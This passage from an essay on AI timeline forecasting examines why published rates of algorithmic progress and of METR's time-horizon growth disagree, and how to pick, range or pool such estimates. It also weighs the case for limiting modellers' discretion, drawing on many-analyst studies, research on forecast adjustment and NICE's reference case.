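The last column assumes that compute grows fivefold each year. It shows the result of copying each figure directly into the formula, which would be a mistake for some of the figures.

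### Why the figures differ

Estimates depend on the choice of target even within one field. Erdil and Besiroglu also studied image classifiers, and their rate of 0.4 OOM a year means a halving about every 9 months, compared with every 16 months in Hernandez and Brown. One likely reason is that AlexNet's accuracy was low by 2019 standards. Researchers were designing networks to get much higher scores, and any compute they saved at AlexNet's level was a by-product. In MIRI's analysis the rate also varies with the capability level, which is why the method of averaging can change the result from 16 to 60.

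Studies also differ in how much of the training process they cover. According to Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Anthropic's figures, reported by IT之家, show the same pattern over a shorter time. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. A study that measured loss, as Ho and colleagues' did, would find almost no algorithmic progress between these three models.

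A study that counts everything can have the opposite problem. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training behind o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, probably took less than 10% of the compute that went into pretraining GPT-4o. With that small addition, the capability index rose by 15.5 points. This was an enormous gain in efficiency, but developers can't repeat it with so little extra compute. Compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months when Epoch AI made the estimate, so it was on course to become a large part of the total. A rate measured across the years when reasoning training was new and used little compute may therefore be too high for later years.

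The largest gap is between estimates of frontier progress and estimates of catch-up progress. Frontier progress is the extra capability that better methods give the largest training run. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match something a larger model has already done. Catching up is easier, partly because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. The small model's compute total leaves out the compute used for the large one, so the small model looks more efficient than the whole process was.

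A timeline model is usually used to estimate when the leading developer will reach a level that nobody has reached, so it needs the frontier rate. The catch-up rate is for estimating how soon everyone else can follow. Even for that purpose, MIRI expects a lower rate over the next year than the headline figure, about 20 times, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

### Three rates that seem to agree

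When estimates disagree, the modeller at least knows to look closer. Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that three nearly equal estimates describe three different things. Ho and colleagues estimated a halving time of 8 months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that progress was about 4 times a year, which is a halving every 6 months. The price study's figure of 3 times a year is a halving about every seven and a half months.

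For Ho and colleagues, Byrnes relies on the ablation results, which suggest that much of the trend comes from one old invention whose benefit grows as training runs get larger. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM were ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, a trend fitted through those years would show an extra gain of about 39% a year, even if nobody had invented anything in between.

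Byrnes thinks that Amodei's figure probably includes some double counting. Suppose a company's chips do useful work 60% of the time. The company buys more chips, which are harder to coordinate, and the share falls to 40%. Engineers then get it back up to 60%, which people inside the company would count as a 1.5-fold improvement. But the company now has more chips working at the original efficiency, so the growth in compute already includes the whole gain. A modeller who multiplies growth in compute by an insider's estimate of algorithmic progress may therefore count this work twice. Such improvements are also limited, since no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time.

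Byrnes accepts the price study's figure but attributes most of the price decline to distillation. As the best models improve, small models trained on their outputs improve too, so running a model of a given quality gets cheaper. The decline is therefore weak evidence about the compute needed to train the next frontier model.

Byrnes's own estimate is that better learning algorithms, excluding the transformer and the corrected balance of model size and text, have made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018, a gain of about 30% a year. Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small open project that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 and training nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes suggests a possible breakdown: 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold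 from fitting the software to the hardware, and 8-fold from better data.

The breakdown is a guess, and Byrnes says he has no experience training language models. It still shows how much the estimated rate of progress depends on what is counted. If only learning algorithms count, progress from GPT-2 to nanochat was a factor of 1.26 per year. Including the software work raises this to 1.43, and including better data as well raises it to 1.93. A modeller who forgot to remove the hardware gain would get 2.5.

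*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to Byrnes, argues that tenfold is much too low. It credits Muon, a newer procedure for adjusting a network's weights during training, with a twofold saving alone. It also compares three families of models on a common-sense test, all built without distillation or data aimed at the test. Gopher, from 2021, reached the same score with about a tenth of the compute used by Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023, and the Gopher paper describes almost no algorithms that would explain the difference.

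This suggests that a skilled developer's unlisted choices can matter as much as all the inventions since 2018 on Byrnes's list. It isn't evidence of progress over time, because Gopher is the oldest of the three. A study that adds up published inventions will miss such choices, so its total is probably too low. Trend studies capture them, along with the effects of scale, so the trend figure better suits a model that assumes compute will keep growing as it has. If the model assumes compute growth will slow, the ablation results are a reason to lower the trend figure.

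### Errors in the compute figures

Every estimate based on training efficiency also depends on how much compute went into each model, which outsiders have to guess for most recent models. Like McCandlish, Kaplan says that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. Willison (2025) records a similar, earlier correction from Anthropic, which said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

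It is tempting to conclude that algorithmic progress must have been faster than anyone thought, but that depends on which models the errors affect. Let k be the public estimate of a model's compute divided by the true figure. Then

measured progress = true progress − yearly rise in log10(k)

with progress in OOMs a year. If every estimate is three times too high, k never changes and the measured rate is correct. Now suppose that an old model took 10^25 FLOP and an equally capable one took 10^24 two years later, so that the true rate is 3.2 times a year. If analysts have the old model right but put the new one at 3 × 10^24, they measure only 1.8 times a year. If they overestimate only the old one by the same factor, they measure 5.5.

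The errors for Claude probably make progress look slower than it was. Developers published the compute of many early models, including GPT-3, so k was close to 1 for those. It has risen as companies have become more secretive. We can't tell from one company's statement how large the effect is across the industry.

Analysts who infer a model's compute from its benchmark scores also assume part of the answer. If a newer model got the same scores with less compute, they miss the improvement that a study of algorithmic progress is meant to measure.

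MIRI's method is also sensitive to errors in compute estimates, because it uses only the models that set efficiency records. If analysts overestimate a model's compute, a real record may be left out, and if they underestimate it, the model can be wrongly counted as a record.

When overestimates of compute grow over time, they make compute growth look too fast and algorithmic progress too slow, by the same factor. Suppose that one developer's compute really grew 3-fold a year and its algorithmic efficiency 10-fold, but public data give 5 and 6. Both pairs multiply to 30, so a modeller who uses both public figures gets the past growth of effective compute right, while one who corrects compute to 3 but keeps 6 for algorithms gets 18. If compute stopped growing, however, the uncorrected model would project 6-fold annual growth in effective compute when the true rate was 10-fold. So a correction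 to compute data should go into both parameters or neither.

### How METR measures the time horizon

The same difficulty arises with the time horizon in models that extrapolate AI's capabilities rather than its inputs. Published estimates of its growth rate disagree even though nearly all of them use data from one organisation.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each one. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the next step is to fit a logistic curve to the results. In one common form the curve is

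probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the probability is one half. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if β is 0.5 it is a sixteenth. Because two numbers fix the entire curve, the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. A model that improves only on very long tasks can even end up with a shorter 80% horizon, because the fitted curve becomes flatter.

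The doubling time comes from a second fit, of the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date, and it depends on the period covered. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. A 2026 forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. Epoch AI looked for a change in the growth rate and found a 40% increase in October 2024, which would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five. Growth in Epoch AI's own capability index sped up by 90% in April 2024.

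This disagreement shifts the forecast by about a year. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, and reaching a working month of 167 hours would take 3.8 more doublings. AI would get there in spring 2028 if each doubling takes seven months, and in spring 2027 if each takes 3.6 months. The faster rate describes recent progress better, but it covers only a couple of years, and *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending.

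Estimates also depend on which tasks are measured. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found doubling times of two to six months in software and reasoning, and slower growth in self-driving. The horizons differ far more than their growth rates. According to a January post by METR (2026), horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and using a computer than for software. These horizons may not carry over to real jobs.

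A doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. While models were moving through the 2-to-30-minute range, their horizons would have grown faster than their ability, and a modeller who extended the trend from that period to longer tasks would overestimate later growth.

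### Error bars on the time horizon

The horizon estimate for any one model is very imprecise. In its January post, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. The Opus 4.6 interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress even if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

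The intervals are so wide because the best models now fail few of the tasks. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, the data can't show where its success rate would fall to one half. To keep up with the models, METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number lasting at least 8 hours, from 14 to 31. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

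Errors in the human task times affect the doubling time much less, for the same reason that a constant error in compute does no harm. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler's November reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

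An error that grows with task length would change the slope. Human times are least reliable for the longest tasks, which matter most for recent models. METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. If those estimates are too long, recent progress looks faster than it was. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data.

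Corrections to the analysis can also affect new models more than old ones. In March, METR (2026) fixed a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. If a trend had shown six doublings in two years and only its last point fell by that much, the doubling time would rise from 4 months to about 4.2. This change is negligible for most forecasts and much smaller than the effect of choosing a different starting year.

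A modeller can use METR's slope with some confidence if they state the period it covers. The starting point should have its own wide distribution, preferably based on several recent models instead of only the latest.

### Choosing, ranging or pooling

With several estimates in hand, a modeller can pick one, use a range that covers them all, or combine them into a single figure.

Picking one estimate makes sense when only one study measured the quantity the model needs. For efficiency gains in frontier training across all its stages, the Rosetta Stone estimate of 6 times a year is closer to what the model needs than Ho and colleagues' 3, which leaves out later training, or MIRI's 16 to 60, which describes catching up. The drawback is that the study's interval covers only its own statistical error, not the chance that the modeller picked the wrong study.

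A simulation can account for disagreement between studies by choosing one at random in each run, with whatever weights the modeller thinks fair, and then drawing a rate from that study's distribution. Using the lowest and highest published figures as the ends of an interval is simpler, but the most extreme studies then determine its width, and adding another poor study can widen the range but never narrow it.

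Pooling produces one estimate by giving more weight to the more precise studies. The standard method weights each by the inverse of its variance, the square of its standard error:

pooled estimate = (x1 / v1 + x2 / v2) / (1 / v1 + 1 / v2)

pooled variance = 1 / (1 / v1 + 1 / v2)

Here x1 and x2 are the estimates and v1 and v2 are their variances. The modeller should enter growth rates as orders of magnitude (OOMs), because they multiply. Each variance should also include a second term for how far the quantity the study measured might be from the one in the model. No dataset provides that term, so the modeller has to judge its size, and leaving it out is the same as setting it to zero.

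Take 0.48 OOM a year, or 3 times, from an older study of pretraining, and 0.78 OOM, or 6 times, from a newer one that covers more of the training process. The errors in this example are invented. Suppose that the older study has a sampling variance of 0.01 and the newer one 0.02. On those figures alone the older study gets twice the weight, and the pooled rate is 0.58 OOM, or 3.8 times a year. But the older study is also less relevant. Adding 0.04 to its variance and 0.02 to the newer one's gives totals of 0.05 and 0.04. The weights are then 20 and 25, and

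(20 × 0.48 + 25 × 0.78) / 45 = 0.65 OOM a year

or 4.4 times. The pooled variance is 1/45, for a standard deviation of 0.15 and an 80% interval of about 2.9 to 6.9 times a year.

The formula goes wrong when the studies measure different things. The pooled variance is the same whether the estimates nearly agree or contradict each other. A simple check is to divide the gap between two estimates by the standard deviation of their difference. In the example, the gap is 0.30 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.05 + 0.04, which is also 0.30, so the two are compatible. If the newer estimate were MIRI's 1.76 OOMs with the same variance, the gap would be more than four standard deviations. The formula would still return a rate of about 15.5 times a year, with the same narrow interval, but that rate would describe neither frontier progress nor catching up.

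Even when estimates agree, they may not measure the same quantity, as with the three similar rates that Byrnes examined. A modeller has to check what each study measured before using its estimate in a calculation.

Pooling also assumes that the studies' errors are independent. MIRI's analysis uses Epoch AI's compute estimates, so a mistake in those estimates could affect both that analysis and Epoch AI's own work. If the errors in the example had a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the pooled rate would be 0.20 instead of 0.15. That is no more precise than the newer study alone, so including the older one would do little except shift the pooled rate towards its own value. In the extreme case, two published figures come from the same paper, so the second adds no information and the modeller should drop it.

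When it is unclear whether two studies measured the same thing, picking one at random for each run is safer than pooling them. With equal weights and the same invented errors, this gives an average of 0.63 OOM a year, almost the same as pooling, but a standard deviation of 0.26 instead of 0.15. Over ten years of growth at a constant rate, the standard deviation of total growth is 2.6 OOMs instead of 1.5.

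## The argument for limiting the modeller's discretion

When studies disagree, somebody has to decide whether to pick one, draw one at random or pool them. That decision is part of modeller discretion, which covers every choice of source, value, adjustment or equation that a model's author can make after seeing what it does to the result. Some forecasters want to leave the author as few of these choices as possible and to enter published estimates as they stand. Their argument has five steps:

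1. A timeline model has many free choices, and its date is sensitive to them.
2. Its authors can see the date while they choose, and they usually have a prior view about when advanced AI will arrive.
3. The date may therefore restate their view while looking like independent evidence for it.
4. Authors can't tune a value that someone else fixed for another purpose.
5. A model built on such values is therefore more informative.

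Allowing three values for each input in the simple formula from the first section gives 27 combinations, with waits from 2.7 to 11.3 years. The values are a gap of 4, 6 or 8 OOMs, compute growth of 3, 4 or 5 times a year, and algorithmic progress of 1.7, 3 or 6 times a year. Eleven of the combinations give waits under five years and seven give waits over seven years, so a modeller who expected a short or a long wait could find respectable inputs that produce it.

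Tuning does harm because readers count the same opinion twice. Suppose a forecaster's hunch about the date and an untuned calculation each have a typical error of six years, and the two errors are unrelated. Their average then has a typical error of about 4.2 years. If the forecaster adjusts the inputs until the calculation agrees with the hunch, the average is no better than the hunch, but readers who don't know about the tuning will think it is more accurate. The tuned model does show that the hunch is compatible with some set of reasonable inputs, which is useful to know but much weaker evidence than an independent calculation.

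Critics of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, complained that its team had tuned the parameters to match intuition. A modeller can do this honestly, and even without meaning to, because anyone who gets a strange date will naturally look for the input that caused it.

External values have other advantages that don't depend on anyone's motives. A second person can rebuild and update the model from its sources. Disagreements are also easier to locate. Two modellers who used their own judgement throughout may learn only that their judgements differ. With external values, if they forecast 2030 and 2038 and one used 6 times a year for algorithmic progress where the other used 3, they can rerun the model with that one value changed and see how much of the eight-year gap it explains.

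### How much free choices change a result

Researchers in other fields have measured how much results depend on analysts' choices by giving many analysts the same data and the same question. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 players and 146,028 player-referee pairs. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position or height. Their median estimate was that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest-skinned, but the estimates ranged from 11% lower to almost three times as high. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect.

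That range exaggerates the disagreement a little. Twenty-six of the 29 estimates were between 11% lower and 48% higher, and the two largest had very wide error bars. Still, a reader who saw only one of the 29 analyses had roughly a one-in-three chance of reading that the data showed no clear effect.

*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger test, in which 161 researchers in 73 teams used the same survey data from 31 countries to examine whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams produced 1,253 usable statistical models, no two of them identical. About a quarter showed a significant negative effect, 17% a significant positive one, and the rest no clear effect. When asked for an overall verdict, the teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 cases, supported it in 23 and called it untestable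 with these data in 12.

The organisers then tried to find which choices had caused the spread. They catalogued 107 decisions that at least three teams had made, and found that the research design explained only 2.6% of the variation in the numerical results. Over 95% remained unexplained even after they also accounted for the researchers' skills and beliefs, apparently because the results depended on many small steps that nobody would think to list.

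Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses. They could choose between measures of immigration, and the survey covered six areas of policy, from pensions to housing, so some of the spread reflects real differences between questions. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they meant to reproduce a common situation in social science, where a researcher has a general hypothesis and data that seem suitable. Both points apply to timeline models, where "the rate of algorithmic progress" also covers several quantities.

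Timeline models probably leave more room for choice than either study did. The football analysts had records of red cards, which limited the results a sensible analysis could reach. Timeline modellers have no comparable data, because the AI whose arrival they are forecasting doesn't exist yet. In Convergence Analysis's test of the Direct Approach, changing one polled input moved the median by more than 40 years.

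These studies also give reason not to take a published estimate at face value. Most external estimates come from a single team, and another team might have reached a different result from the same data, so the true uncertainty is often wider than the published interval. The argument for using external values must therefore be that this variation is unrelated to the modeller's own view. Unrelated errors partly cancel when a model has many inputs, whereas a modeller's preference for an early or late date can push every input in the same direction.

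### Whether people steer towards the answer they expect

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) studied the choices of method that analysts make after seeing results, which they called researcher degrees of freedom. They generated random data for two groups with no real difference between them, then counted how often an analyst who tried a few ordinary variations of the analysis would find a statistically significant difference. By convention, this should happen 5% of the time.

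| What the analyst is free to do | Rate of false findings |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Use either of two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people to each group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Take gender into account or leave it out | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and drop any one of them | 12.6% |
| All of these | 60.7% |

No single choice does much damage. Together they let an analyst find an effect in pure noise more often than not.

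Simmons and colleagues also used these freedoms on real people to "prove" that listening to a song could make them younger. Students who had listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by their dates of birth, than students who had heard a different song. The difference was statistically significant only after a correction for the age of each student's father. The short version of the write-up omitted a third song, about a dozen other questions, and the fact that the experimenters had checked the results after every ten or so participants and stopped when they liked them.

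The simulation shows what effect searching can have, but it doesn't measure how often people search. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to looking at their results before deciding when to stop collecting data. Those scientists wanted a publishable finding, whereas a timeline modeller can publish any date. The modeller is tempted to get a date that seems right, so the relevant evidence is about whether people's expectations affect their results.

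The many-analyst studies provide surprisingly weak evidence that analysts' prior beliefs influence their results. Before the teams received the data, Silberzahn and colleagues asked the team leaders whether they believed the hypothesis. Those beliefs correlated with the final estimates at only 0.14, and the error bars included zero. Beliefs reported when the teams submitted their final analyses correlated at 0.43, which suggests that the analysts changed their minds in response to their results. Breznau and colleagues also found no significant link between prior beliefs and results.

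*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reanalysed the same immigration data and came to the opposite conclusion. Teams in favour of immigration found more positive effects than teams against it, and five design decisions accounted for about two-thirds of the difference. Borjas and Breznau argue that the original study hid the link by controlling for the choice of statistical model, because ideology affected the results through that choice. However, the raw differences were small and became large only after an adjustment for the researchers' academic disciplines.

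Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, say that the finding depends on a coding error that dropped 80 data points from four teams, all of which contradicted it. With the error corrected, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Borjas and Breznau, in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, reject the criticism but acknowledge that their sample was small. The study's finding about how analysts' choices affect results therefore seems to depend on such choices itself. Until someone settles the dispute, the study is weak evidence in either direction.

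A randomised experiment gives clearer evidence of less deliberate steering. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors’ biases*, gave a programming task to applicants for research jobs at an international economic organisation. The experiment randomised whether a particular simple mistake led to an expected or an unexpected result. Applicants were about 20% more likely to catch the mistake when the result was unexpected. In the same way, a modeller who expects 2032 could produce a biased date without choosing a biased input, by checking the code and sources if the first run gives 2095 but publishing if it gives 2032.

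There is strong evidence that results depend heavily on analysts' free choices. Whether prior beliefs determine those choices is less clear, because the evidence is mixed and no study has measured the effect of prior beliefs in timeline models. But the analysts in the large experiments had little to gain from any particular answer, and Breznau's teams were promised co-authorship whatever they found. Many timeline modellers have already said publicly when they expect advanced AI, so they probably have a stronger incentive to confirm their forecasts.

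### Whether judgement makes forecasts worse

A separate argument for external values is that human judgement adds error even when nobody is biased. Its best-known support is a 2000 review by the psychologist William Grove and colleagues. They collected studies that compared experts' predictions, such as a clinician's diagnosis, with those of a formula or statistical rule. The formula did clearly better in 63 studies, the experts did clearly better in 8, and the two did about equally well in 65. The experts' training and experience made no measurable difference.

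This supports using a model more than it supports any particular source for the inputs. In most of these comparisons, the expert and the formula had similar information but combined it differently. A timeline model already combines its inputs by formula. The formulas in the review also had a great advantage because their makers could fit them to past cases with known outcomes. A modeller can't estimate the compute requirement for transformative AI this way, because there are no past arrivals of transformative AI to fit it to.

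Research on sales forecasts is closer to the timeline modeller's situation, since it tests whether people improve a statistical estimate by adjusting it. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Software forecast demand for each product, and staff then adjusted the forecast for things the software didn't take into account, such as a coming promotion. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy in three of the four companies.

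Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, describe the same companies in more detail. The food manufacturer's staff changed 91% of the software's forecasts. Across the three companies where adjusting helped, it reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points, but some kinds of adjustment did far better than others:

- Large adjustments tended to help, probably because staff made them only when they had solid information and were willing to defend the change.
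- Small adjustments made little difference and sometimes did harm.
- Downward adjustments helped much more than upward ones. More than a third of the upward adjustments were in the wrong direction altogether.

If staff had made only the downward adjustments, the improvement would have been over 20 points. Fildes and Goodwin attribute the difference to optimism about sales.

Newer data are less favourable to judgement. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that staff adjustments typically improved the software's forecasts for just over half of products. They found little sign that staff made good use of information the software lacked. Staff often seemed to react to irrelevant cues.

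This suggests that an adjustment needs a specific reason, preferably a fact the published estimate leaves out, and that many small corrections are a waste of effort. Cotra's 2020 report made a large adjustment of this kind when it assumed slower algorithmic progress than the published figure. The rule about direction doesn't carry over to timeline models, because nobody knows whether modellers tend to err early or late. Sales staff also learn within weeks how their last forecast turned out. If adjustments help only about half the time with that much feedback, a forecaster who has to wait ten years for it should be cautious about making them.

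Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked 15 experts on AI forecasting which methods researchers should prioritise. The experts considered statistical methods more promising than judgement, which they saw as a useful supplement.

### Objections to relying on external values

Choosing a source is itself a use of discretion. Published rates of algorithmic progress differ so widely that a modeller can promise to use only external estimates and still get almost any date, which limits how much the promise achieves. The modeller does lose some freedom, because they can use only the values that have been published rather than any value in a continuous range. Readers can also compare the chosen estimate with the other published ones. They can ask why the modeller used a 2020 study of image classifiers when a broader study came out in 2025, but they would have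 little to ask about a number chosen by intuition.

Others object that the equations matter more than the parameter values. In Davidson's model, letting AI help with the research cuts the crossing time by more than half, and Epoch AI's forecast for notable models in 2030 is more than twice as high with constant percentage growth as with linear growth. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability*, a review covering several disciplines, lists the choice of model, parameters and method and the preparation of data as separate sources of flexibility, and external parameter values restrict only the choice of parameters.

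There seems to be no full reply to this objection. Fixing the parameters does make the effect of an equation visible, because any difference between the results of two models with the same inputs must come from their structure. But a modeller who wants a particular date and can't change the values could still get it by adding a feedback loop. A rule about inputs therefore also needs a rule about equations, such as requiring modellers to publish the result of the simplest version of their model next to that of their preferred version.

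A third complaint is that a precise figure for the wrong quantity can mislead more than a guess about the right one. In the sales study, the retailer's upward adjustments seemed to make its forecasts much worse, raising the average error from 32% to 65%. Fildes and Goodwin found that the staff were actually estimating how much stock would be enough in all but extreme cases, which is a higher number than likely sales. Anyone who used these figures as estimates of demand would have been badly wrong, however carefully the staff had worked. Economists have made a similar criticism of parameters that their colleagues borrow from one setting for use in another.

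Extrapolation works best when the data measure what is being forecast. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, a direct measure of playing strength, and correctly predicted that one would overtake the human champion in 1997. A rate of progress on image classifiers has no such direct connection to the date when AI can do a scientist's job. Supporters of external values can answer that the modeller should then adjust the figure openly and show the original alongside it. But this concedes some discretion to the modeller, who must choose the size of the adjustment.

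Finally, published estimates often share authors and data. A large share of the figures in this field come from Epoch AI or use its dataset, so a model with ten external inputs may depend on one group's decisions about which systems to include. People who measure algorithmic progress today also know that timeline modellers will use the result, and some of them build timeline models too, which weakens the claim that outsiders fixed their values "for another purpose". An estimate from 2012 of how fast chips were improving is safer in this respect than one published last year by a group with a well-known forecast, but it is also less relevant.

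### Rules, multiverses and side-by-side results

A modeller can answer part of the objection about sources by writing down the selection rule before running the model. The rule might be to use the most recent study that covers all stages of frontier training, publishes its data and gives an interval, with a cut-off date for new publications. The modeller can also specify in advance what happens if two studies qualify. Similarly, Simmons and colleagues' first requirement is that experimenters decide before collecting data when they will stop, and report the rule they used, which can be arbitrary.

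Setting rules in advance stops modellers from adjusting parameters after seeing the results, but it doesn't make them agree. The 73 teams in Breznau's study all submitted their analysis plans before running their models, and they still found effects in opposite directions. A rule also constrains modellers less if they already know the literature. Most timeline modellers can guess roughly which date a given study will lead to, so they could choose a rule that produces the date they want.

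Publishing the code is only a partial remedy. Simmons and colleagues support open data but don't think it solves the problem, because it leaves readers to discover which choices mattered. An interactive timeline model with a slider for each parameter has the same weakness. Readers can test any combination, but few will try enough of them to find out that the date depends mostly on two sliders.

In a multiverse analysis the author does that work. The modeller lists the defensible options for each choice, runs the model on every combination and reports all the results. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*, the football study recommends this for researchers who can't recruit dozens of teams. The 27 combinations from the start of this section are a small multiverse, and averaging the waits for each option shows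 which choice matters most:

| Input | Options | Average wait with each option |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 4, 6 or 8 OOMs | 3.9, 5.8 or 7.7 years |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.7, 3 or 6 times a year | 7.4, 5.6 or 4.4 years |
| Compute growth | 3, 4 or 5 times a year | 6.5, 5.7 or 5.2 years |

Changing the gap moves the average by almost four years, while changing compute growth moves it by just over one. Debating compute growth would therefore be mostly wasted effort here, even though it is the input with the best data.

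The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten choices with three options each give 59,049, which a computer can manage for a simple model, though perhaps not for one that takes an hour per run. The results also aren't a probability distribution, because some options deserve more weight than others. Eleven of the 27 waits are under five years, but that doesn't make the probability of such a wait 11 in 27. Someone also still has to decide which options are defensible.

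Breznau and colleagues tested how well a multiverse reproduces what real analysts do. In their 2,304 simulated models, 23 known decisions explained about 16% of the variation in results. Among the real teams, the catalogued decisions explained far less. A multiverse starts from one team's way of working, so it leaves out choices the team didn't notice it was making. For a timeline model, those might include how to define "transformative AI" or whether to measure progress by training compute.

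Reporting results with and without each adjustment is simpler and probably does the most good for the effort involved. Simmons and colleagues require authors who exclude some observations to also report the result with those observations included, and authors who control for another variable to also report the result without it. The second requirement would have exposed the trick in the Beatles experiment, since the effect was not significant without the fathers' ages.

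Suppose a timeline model has a millionfold gap to close, compute grows 5-fold a year, and a published estimate says algorithms improve 3-fold a year. The wait is then 5.1 years. If the modeller thinks the study missed the later stages of training and raises the algorithmic rate to 6-fold, the wait falls to 4.1 years. A reader who sees both figures knows that the adjustment shortens the wait by one year and can reject it without rejecting the model. A modeller who makes several adjustments should also show the date after each one, because if they all move the date in the same direction, the modeller may be steering the result.

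### How British health care made outside inputs a rule

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on whether new treatments are worth their price. The company that sells a drug usually builds the economic model and knows what result it needs. NICE therefore prescribes a "reference case", the methods and values that every submission has to use for its main analysis. Companies must measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year of life for less if the patient is in poor health. They must normally describe patients' health with a standard questionnaire and value it according to the preferences of the British public. They must also discount future costs and benefits by 3.5% a year.

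NICE doesn't let the company choose the discount rate because the choice can greatly affect the result. A year of good health 30 years from now counts for 0.36 of a year today at a rate of 3.5%, but 0.64 at 1.5%. For a treatment given to children, the lower rate could nearly double the calculated benefit without any change in the medical evidence.

NICE allows exceptions, but the company has to argue for them. The company can submit further analyses that use other methods if it explains why and keeps them separate from the reference case. It can use a different measure of health if it has evidence that the standard questionnaire misses what matters in a particular disease. NICE will also consider the 1.5% rate for treatments that restore people to full or nearly full health for a very long time, if those people would otherwise have died or lived with severe impairment and the treatment doesn't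 expose the health service to large costs it can't recover.

NICE's reference case mainly standardises the values that aren't specific to any one drug, so that the results for different drugs are comparable. The company still estimates how well its own drug works, usually from its own trials, and independent reviewers check the model.

Timeline modellers could do the same with the inputs they all need, such as growth in compute, spending and chip performance. Each modeller would report one date based on an agreed set of published values and another based on their own preferred values. The difference between the two dates would show how much the modeller's choices of value affected the forecast. NICE can insist on its reference case because companies need its approval. No one has that power over timeline modellers, so they would have to adopt a common baseline voluntarily and agree on who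 updates it.

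## What later data showed about forecasts built on external inputs

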